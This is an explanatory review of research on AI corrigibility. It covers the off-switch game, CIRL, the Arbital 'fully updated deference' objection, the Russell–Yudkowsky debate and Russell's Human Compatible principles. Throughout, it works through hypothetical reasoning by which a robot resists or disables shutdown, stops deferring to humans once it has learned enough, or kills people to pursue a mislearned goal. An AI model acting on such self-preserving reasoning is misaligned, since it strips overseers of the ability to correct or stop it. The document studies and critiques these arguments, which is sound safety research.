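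Checking a program's predictions doesn't always reveal that its model of the human is wrong. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A program that identifies the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong could easily score worse. Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case was Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations, but it may be false, and no amount of data about his choices would lead a standard IRL program to reject it.

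Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They divided a person into a reward function *r* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the result, *p*(*r*). Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't work back to *r*, because every reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Here are three explanations that fit anybody:

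- The person values nothing, and would behave this way whatever the rewards were.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he or she does, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what he or she does, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here. The three explanations above are among the simplest, since specifying them takes little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify people's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for wine or chocolate. They conjectured that realistic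 explanations are more complex, and supported this with arguments but didn't prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann treated an explanation of someone's behavior as having two parts: what she wants and how she acts on it. They proved that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both parts gives another explanation of about the same complexity. A woman who makes coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what she wants. She may also hate coffee and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, like the "anti-rational" player in Wängberg and colleagues' version of the off-switch game. Both explanations make the same predictions in all circumstances, so testing the robot's predictions could not show which one is right.

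Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They still saw some reason for hope, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

CIRL contains such an assumption in πᴴ, the rule that tells R how H's actions depend on θ. Any method that learns values from behaviour needs something similar, so the theorem is not an objection to CIRL in particular. But it does mean that R can't discover the right πᴴ just by watching H for longer. The rules in common use are still crude. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that IRL researchers mostly assume people are optimal, noisily rational, or follow a related rule called causal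 entropy maximisation, and that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex.

### More rounds and costly questions

Small changes to the off-switch game can also stop R from obeying, even if its model of H is correct. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later forum post, relaxed three of the game's assumptions in turn: that it lasts one round, that H is rational, and that asking H carries no penalty.

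Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game the robot would obey. Here it learns only that this action is bad, and the other might be good for the remaining 99 rounds. So the robot stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next. If the human agrees, the robot can earn 99 points that it would have lost by shutting down.

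The robot ignores the command because the human has only two possible answers, and so must also use "shut off" to mean "not that one". Freedman and Gleave fixed this by adding a third answer, "wait", which lets the human reject a proposal without switching the robot off. The human will then choose "shut off" only if the robot has nothing worthwhile to do. The robot therefore no longer has a reason to stay on after that answer, provided the human uses "wait" and "shut off" as the robot expects.

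Longer games also make it harder for H to be rational. H may have to approve a plan with many steps and conditions, and people are more likely to misjudge such a plan than a single action, which gives R more reason to overrule H. Freedman and Gleave suggested asking H only about small, simple actions, but R would then have to ask many questions. A household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would be practically useless. As in Benavoli and colleagues' game, the best robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, although it may still shut down when told to.

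Freedman and Gleave found some reassurance in how their robots disobeyed. The robots typically paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the action that H had just rejected. In their post, Freedman and Gleave therefore propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and call for research on how much is enough. Their reassurance doesn't apply to Carey's faulty robot, which is told to stop and then takes the action that loses H 50 points.

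A commenter on the post thought it should have paid more attention to misspecification than to irrationality. If R knows exactly how H tends to go wrong, it can allow for H's mistakes and they do little harm, but they do damage when R is wrong about them. The commenter also doubted that small actions are always safe to approve, since a person checking individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they add up to. The reply on the post's behalf accepted both points. It said that removing every error from a model of human behaviour would require fully simulating human minds, and favoured systems that stay uncertain about which model of H is right.

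## The objection that a learning machine stops deferring

If R defers because it is uncertain, it has less reason to defer as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that H's answer is R's only source of information in their game. A real robot could also learn by reading, watching people or questioning them, and then act without deferring to H.

The article *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this gap into a general objection. It appeared on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, and describes the state of research "as of 2017". Readers usually attribute it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares.

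### Why R at first prefers shutdown

Suppose R gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the right one. They differ so much that no single outcome is close to the best for all three. R also believes that people tend to do things that score fairly well on whichever function is right.

R comes to favour U₁ and starts to optimise it, but then its programmers move to press the shutdown button. R concludes that U₁ must be wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of 50% each. The Arbital article lists five options for R. To compare them, suppose that R scores 100 on one remaining function and 0 on the other if it works on only one, or 50 on each if it divides its effort. If R shuts down, the humans carry on without it and score 60 on the right function.

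| R's option | Average score |
|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| Optimise the average of U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 |

R therefore shuts down. In general, it prefers to do so whenever

½U₂(*m*) + ½U₃(*m*) < ½U₂(*v*₂) + ½U₃(*v*₃)

Here *m* is the outcome R would produce by maximising the average of the two functions. The humans would produce *v*₂ if U₂ were right and *v*₃ if U₃ were right. R can still defer to the humans because they know which function to aim at, even if R believes that they are less capable than it is and want something slightly different from either function.

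This doesn't work for every pair of functions. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with each probably beats anything humans would plausibly do, so R would ignore the button. R is more likely to defer when it considers more functions. If 1,000 equally likely functions competed for the same resources, R would achieve only a thousandth of the maximum on the right one by dividing its effort, and humans would only have to do better than that for R to defer.

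### The sixth option

The objection adds another option, in which R avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about which function is right, and then optimises that function alone. If R expects to identify the right function with probability *q*, this option is worth 100*q* on the scores above. Shutdown is worth 60, so R resists it once *q* exceeds 0.6. *q* starts at 0.5, and asking the programmers a few questions might be enough to raise it above 0.6.

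R shut down because the humans' behaviour depends on which function is right, but R can also learn from that behaviour, which weakens its reason to defer. The less capable the humans are compared with R, the less certain R has to become before it prefers to do the job itself.

The figure of 60 is pessimistic because it assumes that the humans continue unaided. They would more likely repair and restart R, or build a better machine, and R should count what the repaired or new machine would achieve. If R expected the repaired version to reach 95, it would resist only if *q* exceeded 0.95. But R would expect this only if it thought the programmers were correcting a mistake. If they are replacing U₂ and U₃ with something that scores badly on both, R has the same reason to resist as a chess robot whose owner wants it to play less chess.

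This can affect R's behaviour before R has learned anything. When the programmers reach for the button, R doesn't know whether it will end up pursuing U₂ or U₃, but it can foresee that in either case it will prefer to have stayed on, so it protects itself now. Arbital's article adds that if people can predict that R will eventually want to act without interference, a sufficiently intelligent R can predict this too, and will behave as if it had already finished learning. The article suggests that reasoning at the upper end of human ability, or "perhaps even infrahuman reasoning", would be enough for this.

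### Doubt that no evidence can settle

According to Arbital, a designer who tried to block the sixth option by making R believe it can never find out which function is right would also remove R's reason to defer. R shut down in the example because it thought people would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ was right, and if they would, R can learn about the right function by watching them. If people would do the same thing in both cases, and that action would score reasonably well on both functions, then R can probably find an action that scores even better on both, and it doesn't need the humans.

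The remaining possibility is that the right function has no connection with anything R could observe. R then averages over its doubts and maximises

*U* = P(1) · U₁ + P(2) · U₂ + P(3) · U₃

where each P is the probability that R still gives that function. The probabilities no longer change, so this is a fixed utility function like any other, and a robot with a fixed utility function has the usual reason to protect itself.

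*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), a short forum post whose comments date from about 2019, makes the same point. It proposes that people who hope uncertainty will make machines cautious should think instead about expected information gain, which is how far R expects its beliefs to move. The formal measure is the expected KL divergence between R's beliefs some number of steps from now and its beliefs today, or roughly how poorly today's beliefs will approximate the later ones. If R is split evenly between two functions and expects a reliable answer, the expected gain is one bit. If it expects an answer as random as a coin toss, the gain is zero, although R is just as uncertain.

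This gain can't last, because an R with two equally likely candidates can expect to learn at most one bit about which is right, however long it watches, and an R with 1,000 candidates at most about ten. According to the post, the gain goes to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the cited theorem covers only the limit, not the speed. The speed matters in practice because a robot that takes decades to learn what people want might defer for most of that time.

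### What R ends up wanting

If the utility function that R reaches after learning everything it reasonably can (*T*) matched what people really value (*V*), nobody would need the off switch. Arbital's article grants this, and says that designers with a prior that made *T* match *V* could simply tell R to improve itself as fast as it could. It also grants that a rule for learning human values is plausibly much simpler than a complete description of them. But it said in 2017 that every formal proposal for such a rule had been "immediately shot down".

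According to the article, *T* will probably be very far from *V* for any prior that people know how to write. R would then resist shutdown for the same reasons as a robot that had *T* as its goal from the start. It would also resist changes to the prior. Suppose the programmers of a self-driving car realise that its list of things passengers might care about leaves out carsickness. Adding carsickness would lead the car to conclusions that are worse by the standard of its present prior.

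The article therefore treats uncertainty about the goal as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of deference. A machine without that uncertainty can't represent the possibility that its goal is wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also calls uncertainty necessary for deferring to humans. That seems too strong as a claim about every possible design, since Nayebi's robot defers because deference ranks first among its objectives. The claim is right about machines that defer because they estimate that the human knows better.

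R would keep deferring if it believed that its own conclusions would be wrong even after it had taken account of all the evidence, including the fact that people are trying to stop it. This is a strange belief, because a machine that sees its programmers reaching for the button will normally update on that and then trust the result. The article compares it to a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. R would need to regard every option except shutting down in this way. The article offers this only as a direction for research, and notes that different decision theories handle the puzzle differently.

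### Russell and Yudkowsky, October 2022

Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander presents the Arbital article as MIRI's response to CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley. This differs a little from the article's own account, which mentions inverse reinforcement learning only in passing and, in a footnote, traces the problem to an analysis of another possible substitute for utility indifference.

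Alexander retells the objection as a sketch. An AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. The humans try to switch it off, arguing that if it lets them, they will build a good world that will at least contain plenty of the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about the colour and learned the answer from the humans, but it never doubted that they wanted paperclips.

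Alexander also distinguishes two aims that tend to be confused in this argument: a "sovereign" AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop it, and a corrigible AI that may be flawed but lets people stop it and try again.

Russell first disputed Alexander's summary of a separate MIRI complaint, that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell thought this applied at most to systems based purely on deep learning, and pointed out that AlphaZero is partly an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train powerful systems to pursue precise goals in fully known environments, or goals defined directly on sensor readings. But in his view, they can't point a system at actual paperclips in the world beyond its webcam. AssistanceZero has since supported both remarks, since it extends AlphaZero to a large assistance game set in a block world whose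 rules the programmers know completely.

Their second disagreement was about whether learning human values only moves the difficulty up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for learning them. Russell compared the problem to calculating the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can do in their head. He argued that writing an algorithm to do it and proving the algorithm correct is still real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule would be progress towards a sovereign, but said it does nothing for shutdown. In his view, for a machine that can still extract information from people, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down".

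The argument does not support a claim as strong as "never". In the example above, R shuts down if it puts its chance of identifying the right function below 60%. It may also shut down if learning would take too long or cause damage in the process.

Russell's main answer was that a Bayesian machine starts with a broad prior and narrows it gradually. As long as it can learn more, it acts cautiously and asks permission. Yudkowsky replied that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He argued that the machine can see that point coming and will defend itself in the meantime.

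### Can H's refusal tell R anything?

Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the sixth option. If R is considering the action "do nothing, keep observing", it should propose this to H and wait, as with any other action, unless it is already certain what H will decide, in which case it is indifferent. H might have good reason to refuse, for instance if R is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell asked "what's the issue?" if observing is guaranteed to be completely harmless.

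R's deference depends on whether its candidate functions disagree about the action. In the Arbital example they agree. If learning is quick and reliable, staying on is worth nearly 100 under both U₂ and U₃, while shutting down is worth 60, so R is sure that staying on is better by about 40 points. It expects a rational H to agree, so it gains nothing by asking. If H presses the switch anyway, R must attribute this to human error, and any chance of such an error gives it a reason to disable the switch beforehand.

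Now add a fourth function, U₄, under which leaving R on is a disaster, 1,000 points worse than shutting it down. R gives U₄ a probability of 1% and expects H to answer wrongly 5% of the time. Compared with shutting down, the two ways of staying on are worth:

- without asking: 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.6
- proposing it and waiting: 0.99 × 0.95 × 40 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 37.1

So R asks H. If H refuses, the probability of U₄ rises to about 16%, and staying on is worth about −127. Shutting down is then R's better option, although R still estimates that H has probably made a mistake.

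Russell is therefore right if the robot's prior includes some possibility under which H has good reason to stop it, and otherwise Yudkowsky is right. Alexander thought the disagreement depended on much the same question, whether the AI could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong model" of human values, and declined to say who was right.

### How wrong can the model be?

Russell thought that MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He wrote that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if somebody gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. He added that if R's prior excluded the exact truth but included a function under which people get 99.9% of the possible value, they would still do far better than without R's help.

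Alexander had claimed the opposite, that the objection applies even if R's final goal differs by only 0.1% from what people want. Russell's figure is a loss in the result, while Alexander's is an error in the goal, which may cause a much larger or smaller loss. Suppose R divides 100 units of effort between a person's food and companionship, and the value to that person is the square root of food × companionship. The best split is 50 and 50, which is worth 50. If R gets the balance slightly wrong and chooses 51 and 49, the result is still worth 49.99. But if R's model leaves out companionship, R puts all 100 units into food and the result is worth 0.

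Yudkowsky expects errors of the second kind. MIRI's concern, he wrote, is that any rule anyone knows how to state will settle on an average "far away from true human values", and that maximising it will destroy everything people care about. He offered to show how any particular rule would fail, but did not prove that every rule would. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives him some support, because it shows that any amount of evidence about people's behaviour can fail to correct a wrong assumption about how they act on their wishes. It doesn't show that the assumptions designers would choose must lead to disaster.

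Russell's reply also has a gap, because a prior that includes the truth is not enough if R misreads the evidence. If R starts out 99% sure of the right function, but its model of human behaviour is wrong, each of H's actions might seem twice as likely under a wrong function as under the right one. After ten such observations, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and R gives the right function a probability of only about 9%.

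### Aligned but not corrigible

Rohin Shah had pointed out both sources of error in the comments on the post about information gain. He did not find fully updated deference "very compelling" as an objection. He had two other worries about relying on uncertainty in a superintelligent machine. Designers can't easily guarantee a prior that includes the truth, which he took to be Carey's point, and no fact about the world determines how R should interpret its observations as evidence about values. If both problems somehow vanished, he wrote, the resulting machine would be "aligned but not corrigible" and would prevent people from shutting it down, which would be fine.

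In reply, michaelcohen was more hopeful about both problems, on the condition that by the time R has stopped learning much, it already has a good grasp of the true utility function, perhaps good enough to identify the best policy. Rohin Shah thought this condition was too strict, since a household robot doesn't need to find the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans the house fairly regularly.

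This is a good defence of assistance games as a description of what a beneficial machine would do. In the Arbital example, R resists shutdown because it expects to do better than the humans whichever of its candidate functions is right. If one of the candidates is right and R can tell which, that expectation is correct, and switching R off would leave people worse off by their own standards.

The defence doesn't help anyone who, like Carey, wants the off switch as insurance against mistakes in the machine's design, such as a wrong prior or a wrong model of human behaviour. According to Arbital's article, corrigibility remains necessary for anyone who doesn't know how to choose a prior that leads to *V*. Greater intelligence won't correct the mistake either, because R uses its existing prior to judge what counts as an error about values. Yudkowsky argued to Russell that if the designers left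 one line of code out of an otherwise perfect learning rule, the machine would not let them put it back.

The objection is a strong reason not to count on uncertainty to make a badly built assistant safe, but it gives little reason to think that a well-built one would do harm. It also matters less for the machines that Alexander thought assistance games could help with in the near term. He imagined a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stay. A robot trying to work out what she wants will stay at home. The objection matters less for such a robot because it still has much to learn from her and little ability to outwit her.

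### Deference as something people want

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes the insurance view. It points out that the off-switch result depends on an AI that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. It proposes a way to make an AI with any goal accept shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests a different reason for R to obey. It considers an agent that receives a request to shut down, treats it as a credible signal of what people want, and updates its beliefs before acting. An agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it has evaded such an order. In the example with six options, R gains about 40 points by staying on to learn. If H's dislike of being disobeyed amounts to more than 40 points, R does better to shut down, even when it has nothing left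 to learn. But R must first have learned how much H minds, which it can never do if its prior leaves out H's wish to be obeyed.

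## How Russell turned the papers into three principles for the public

Russell laid out the off-switch argument for a general audience in the June 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, about five months before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted the first version of *The Off-Switch Game* on November 24.

In the article, someone sends a robot out with only one instruction, to fetch coffee. The robot can't do that "if it is dead", so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch. Russell proposed three principles to remove this incentive. The machine's purpose must be to realise human values, it must start out uncertain what those values are, and it must be able to learn about them by observing people's choices. According to Russell, such a robot benefits when someone switches it off, because it understands that the person is stopping it from doing something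 contrary to human values.

That explanation does not account for a person who presses the switch by mistake. Russell wrote further down that people are "irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed", that their values differ and that some are "just plain evil". But he listed these as difficulties for a machine that is learning values, not as limits on the off-switch argument.

The article doesn't include the wording many people remember, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell (2017) had a version of it on a slide in January 2017, in reply to the suggestion that a machine is safe if nobody gives it human goals such as self-preservation. His reply was that death isn't bad in itself, "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". That month, in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) described CIRL to researchers as a two-player game in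 which the human "usually" acts according to the value function. The public versions mostly left out the game and the word "usually".

### Robots with self-doubt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues revised the off-switch paper on May 25, 2017, and some press coverage followed. BGR published *Messing with robots' self-confidence could prevent the AI apocalypse* on June 7. Templeton, in *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control*, reported that highly confident robots "learned to deactivate the switch". Geere, in *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society*, described a simulation in which confident robots "turned themselves right back on".

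None of this happened. In the off-switch game, the robot, R, compares the expected values of three options and picks one. It doesn't learn to disable anything, and it can't turn itself back on once it is off. The paper's simulations were about how uncertain a designer should make R.

The word "confidence" was also misleading, because it suggests that the robot doubts its own skill. The theorem is about the robot's uncertainty over what H wants. A robot driver can be sure that it drives well and still not know whether its passenger wants the fast road or the scenic one. ZME Science came closer with the phrase "a robot's sense of its own usefulness", since *U* is the value of the action to H.

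Hadfield-Menell gave ZME Science a better example, Facebook's news feed. Facebook's algorithms chose posts based on what people clicked on or shared, and filled some feeds with fake news. A system that was unsure whether clicks showed what readers valued could have referred a suspicious link to a person. Geere also told his readers about an important limit by quoting the researchers' plan to study model misspecification in future work.

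### The TED talk

Russell reached a much larger audience with a talk at the TED conference in April 2017, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced on May 17 in *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017). An undated copy of the talk's page, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), shows 1,465,832 views. Russell told the audience that he was "trying to redefine AI". He had helped to write the usual definition as co-author of what the page describes as the standard AI textbook, used at more than 1,300 universities.

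Russell asked the audience to remember one thing, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He then imagined a robot with a big red off switch on its back. If the robot is certain that it must fetch the coffee, it disables the switch and tasers the other customers in Starbucks. A robot that is uncertain about its objective reasons that the human might switch it off, "but only if I'm doing something wrong", so it leaves the switch alone.

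Russell said that a theorem proves people are better off with such a machine than without it. The off-switch game supports this if the human is rational, since a rational human never loses by having a robot that waits. Carey's sign-error example shows that the guarantee can fail when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

The assumption about rationality came up only after the talk, when Chris Anderson of TED asked why designers couldn't hard-wire a robot to comply whenever a human tries to switch it off. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave a version of the off-switch paper's example, in which a self-driving car carrying a five-year-old alone has to judge how sensible its passenger is.

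Anderson also asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its goals. Russell replied that the robot would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct", because designers would build it to interpret the evidence correctly. Carey and Yudkowsky doubted that designers could count on this.

### The standard model

Russell made the argument most fully in *Human Compatible*, which Viking published in October 2019 (Russell, 2019). He also made the case that month in a New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) excerpted. He wrote the book for general readers but hoped it would also persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions.

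The assumption Russell most wanted to change is part of what he calls the standard model, in which people build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective and set it going. Other fields work the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare. While machines were stupid and could do little, a wrong objective was usually a small problem, because someone could switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again. A more capable machine achieves the wrong objective more completely and has more ways to prevent a correction.

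Russell used social media as his example of harm that has already happened. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. In the book, Russell blamed such algorithms for helping to revive fascism. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

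AI researchers had worked with uncertainty since the 1980s, but mostly uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions. The later essay repeats the off-switch paper's point that the robot can replace an uncertain objective with its average only if it can get no further evidence about the objective. Russell therefore argued that the two models differ mainly in the flow of information about preferences from people to machines at "run-time".

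The standard model can also be seen as one way of playing a CIRL game, as Hadfield-Menell pointed out in a set of slides. H picks a reward function, and R picks actions to maximise it. That is a good strategy if H can write the reward function down correctly. If not, H needs some way to keep informing R.

### Three principles and one game

The principles in *Human Compatible* differ slightly from those in the TED talk, and each corresponds to a part of the CIRL game.

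| *Human Compatible* | TED talk | CIRL game |
|---|---|---|
| "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." | Altruism: the robot's only objective is to realise human values | H and R receive the same reward, which depends on H's θ |
| "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." | Humility: the robot doesn't know what those values are | R starts with a prior over θ, and only H sees θ |
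| "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." | The robot learns mainly by observing human choices | R treats H's actions as evidence about θ |

Russell replaced "values" with "preferences" because people thought he wanted to install his own moral code in machines, and they asked whose values it would contain. He defines a preference as the choice a person would make between two future lives after watching a detailed film of each. People can have different preferences, and the robot is supposed to learn them all.

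Under the first principle, R values its own survival only as a means of helping people. It might avoid damage because its owner would have to pay for repairs. Russell sees no need for a separate law requiring a robot to protect itself, like the one in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. A person may prefer to do some things without help, such as finishing a crossword. The CIRL game can represent this preference because the reward depends on R's action as well as the state of the world.

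The word "initially" in the second principle matters because R is supposed to become less uncertain as it learns. Russell intended the third principle to supply evidence and also to tie the word "preference" to something observable. He thought it was probably meaningless to say that a person has a preference if it would make no difference to any choice they could ever face. Similarly, in the game, R can never distinguish between two values of θ if H would act the same way under both in every situation.

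The book also interprets behaviour broadly, to include the choices people are seen making as well as books, films, television broadcasts and even the way people arrange their homes. A visitor to an empty house could infer from a vase in the middle of a table that the owners don't want it to fall off.

### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell used "provably beneficial" in the TED talk to describe a theorem about a very simple game. He later made the phrase the title of a chapter in *Human Compatible* about something much more ambitious, and there he calls it "an aspiration rather than a promise".

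The theorem Russell hopes for would describe a machine's components, how they are connected and how they learn. It would then prove that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. It would have to hold however intelligent the components became. Russell doesn't require perfect behaviour, because that is almost certainly impossible to compute, or certainty, because a learning machine can be unlucky. For example, a machine might see a roulette ball land on zero forty times in a row by chance and reasonably conclude that the table is rigged.

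Such a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and Russell spends several pages on how they fail. Engineers can prove that a system encrypts a password securely, but an attacker can still work out the password from the sound of the keyboard, because the proof treats the system as purely digital. Similarly, designers might prove that a machine can't rewrite its own code, but the machine could persuade a person to do it.

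Russell compares his theorems' assumption that humans are rational to the assumption in structural engineering that beams are perfectly rigid. Real beams bend, but often so little that the calculation still works. He thinks the assumption about humans is probably much worse, because people "are not even close to being rational". The later essay states the guarantee more exactly than the talk does, saying that a robot solving an assistance game has "non-negative value to humans" under certain assumptions about the robot's prior.

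### What the principles leave out

A robot could satisfy all three principles by watching someone who ignores it and then doing what that person seems to want. The principles leave out the main reason for making CIRL a game, which is that the person may act differently because the robot is learning. Russell adds this point in the book's eighth chapter. A surgeon with a robot student would explain each step and point out mistakes to avoid, which would make no sense if the surgeon were working alone.

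He then retells the game of paperclips and staples, with a human called Harriet and a robot called Robbie. Russell mistakenly writes that it has "only one equilibrium solution", in which two staples mean that Harriet wants staples. The reversed code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips", is also an equilibrium. Russell found his solution by starting with Harriet's natural choice, working out Robbie's best response, then Harriet's best response to that, and so on until nothing changed. The same procedure ends with the reversed code if Harriet starts with it. Presenting only one equilibrium obscures the problem of how a person and a robot come to share a code.

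The chapter does allow for human error in the off-switch game and for the value of Harriet's time. The child in the car is a toddler in the paper, five years old in the TED talk, and two in the chapter.

Russell spends longer on the need for a suitable prior. He asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring as it learns, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is harmless because, if Robbie's prior gives Harriet's true preferences some probability, however small, and Robbie interprets her behaviour correctly, it will learn those preferences and Harriet will never want to switch it off.

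Robbie can also learn the wrong value if its prior rules out the true one. In Russell's example, a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, but Robbie starts out certain that the value lies between 25 and 75 cents, so it ends up certain that the value is 25 cents. This error does no harm in the original game, because Robbie should make 90 staples at either value. But if Robbie's range were 60 to 90 cents, it would settle on 60 and make 90 paperclips, worth $10.80 to Harriet, when 90 staples would have been worth $79.20.

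Russell wrote that as Robbie approaches certainty, it becomes like "the bad old AI systems with fixed objectives", which don't ask permission or let anyone switch them off. He thus conceded a large part of the Arbital objection three years before his exchange with Yudkowsky. His remedy was never to rule out a possible preference in advance. If nothing Robbie knows about explains Harriet's decisions, Robbie should infer that she cares about something else, such as the colour of the sky, and try to find out what it is. Milli and colleagues' robot could also detect that its model was missing something, but it then simply obeyed. Russell knew of no working robot that could do what he proposed.

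Russell pointed out from the start that assuming a single human is a simplification. In the TED talk he called the existence of many people "probably the most difficult part" and illustrated it with two jokes. In one, an assistant that serves only its owner delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that the owner can get to an anniversary dinner. In the other, a household robot that cares about everyone leaves its hungry owner to make his own dinner and goes to South Sudan, where people need it more.

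*Human Compatible* at first treats everyone's preferences equally, then returns to the problem of how to weigh them in its ninth chapter, "Complications: Us". Russell rejects robots that are loyal only to their owners, because an owner may not care about anyone else. The Overcoming Bias post *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes this passage.

Adding up people's rewards requires a common scale, which CIRL doesn't provide. Suppose an action is worth 3 to one person and −2 to another. The total is 1, so R should act. Doubling the second person's scale changes none of that person's choices, but it makes the total −1, so R should not act. The later essay lists comparing rewards between people among the open problems.

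θ also never changes in a CIRL game, whereas people's preferences do. Russell notes in the seventh chapter that nobody is born with adult preferences, and postpones the problem to the ninth. He calls it "a serious philosophical challenge" to the idea of provably beneficial AI. If a robot could persuade someone with an expensive hobby to prefer a cheap one, and the designers judged it by the new preference, the persuasion would count as a success. If they judged it by the old preference, the robot might go on serving a wish that the person no longer has. The essay adds that designers must make sure AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences just to make them easier to satisfy.

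### Guides for researchers

Russell's three numbered principles for robots recall Asimov's laws, and Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described them as echoing those laws "but with less naivete". Russell had encouraged the comparison in the TED talk by calling the second principle "a law of humility". In the book, he calls the parallel "entirely coincidental" and explains that the principles are a guide for researchers and developers, not laws for AI systems to follow.

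Russell's principles describe how to design a robot's objective and what it knows, whereas Asimov's laws are rules the robot has to obey. When the robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown, it does so because of that design, not because a rule requires it.

Russell argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a reason to get around a rule will usually find a way. The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested telling a robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replied that the robot could leave the switch working and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. He compared such rules to tax law, which people have spent thousands of years trying to write without loopholes, and concluded that it is better to make the taxpayer want to pay.

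Russell agreed with Yudkowsky on this point and credits him in a note with arguing in 2004 that building a few great moral principles directly into AIs would be "a sure road to ruin".

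## How reviewers and AI researchers answered Human Compatible

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that capable machines with fixed objectives are dangerous and that uncertainty about the objective would make them safe. Sceptics disputed the first claim. Critics who already knew the earlier papers mostly accepted it but questioned whether anyone could build machines with that uncertainty.

### Would a clever machine know better?

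David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for Nature on October 2, 2019, six days before it came out. He was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. One of Russell's examples is a machine that makes the oceans less acidic and asphyxiates humanity in the process, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine.

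Russell had answered the first point in advance. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article he adapted from the book, he singled out *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a major report that had said superhuman robots are probably not even possible. He was surprised to hear this from AI researchers. In the book, he compares them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they have always known there will never be a cure.

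Leslie's second point is partly about the meaning of "intelligent". *Human Compatible* calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and the ocean machine fits that definition. The definition doesn't settle whether a machine could be that capable and still have so little sense.

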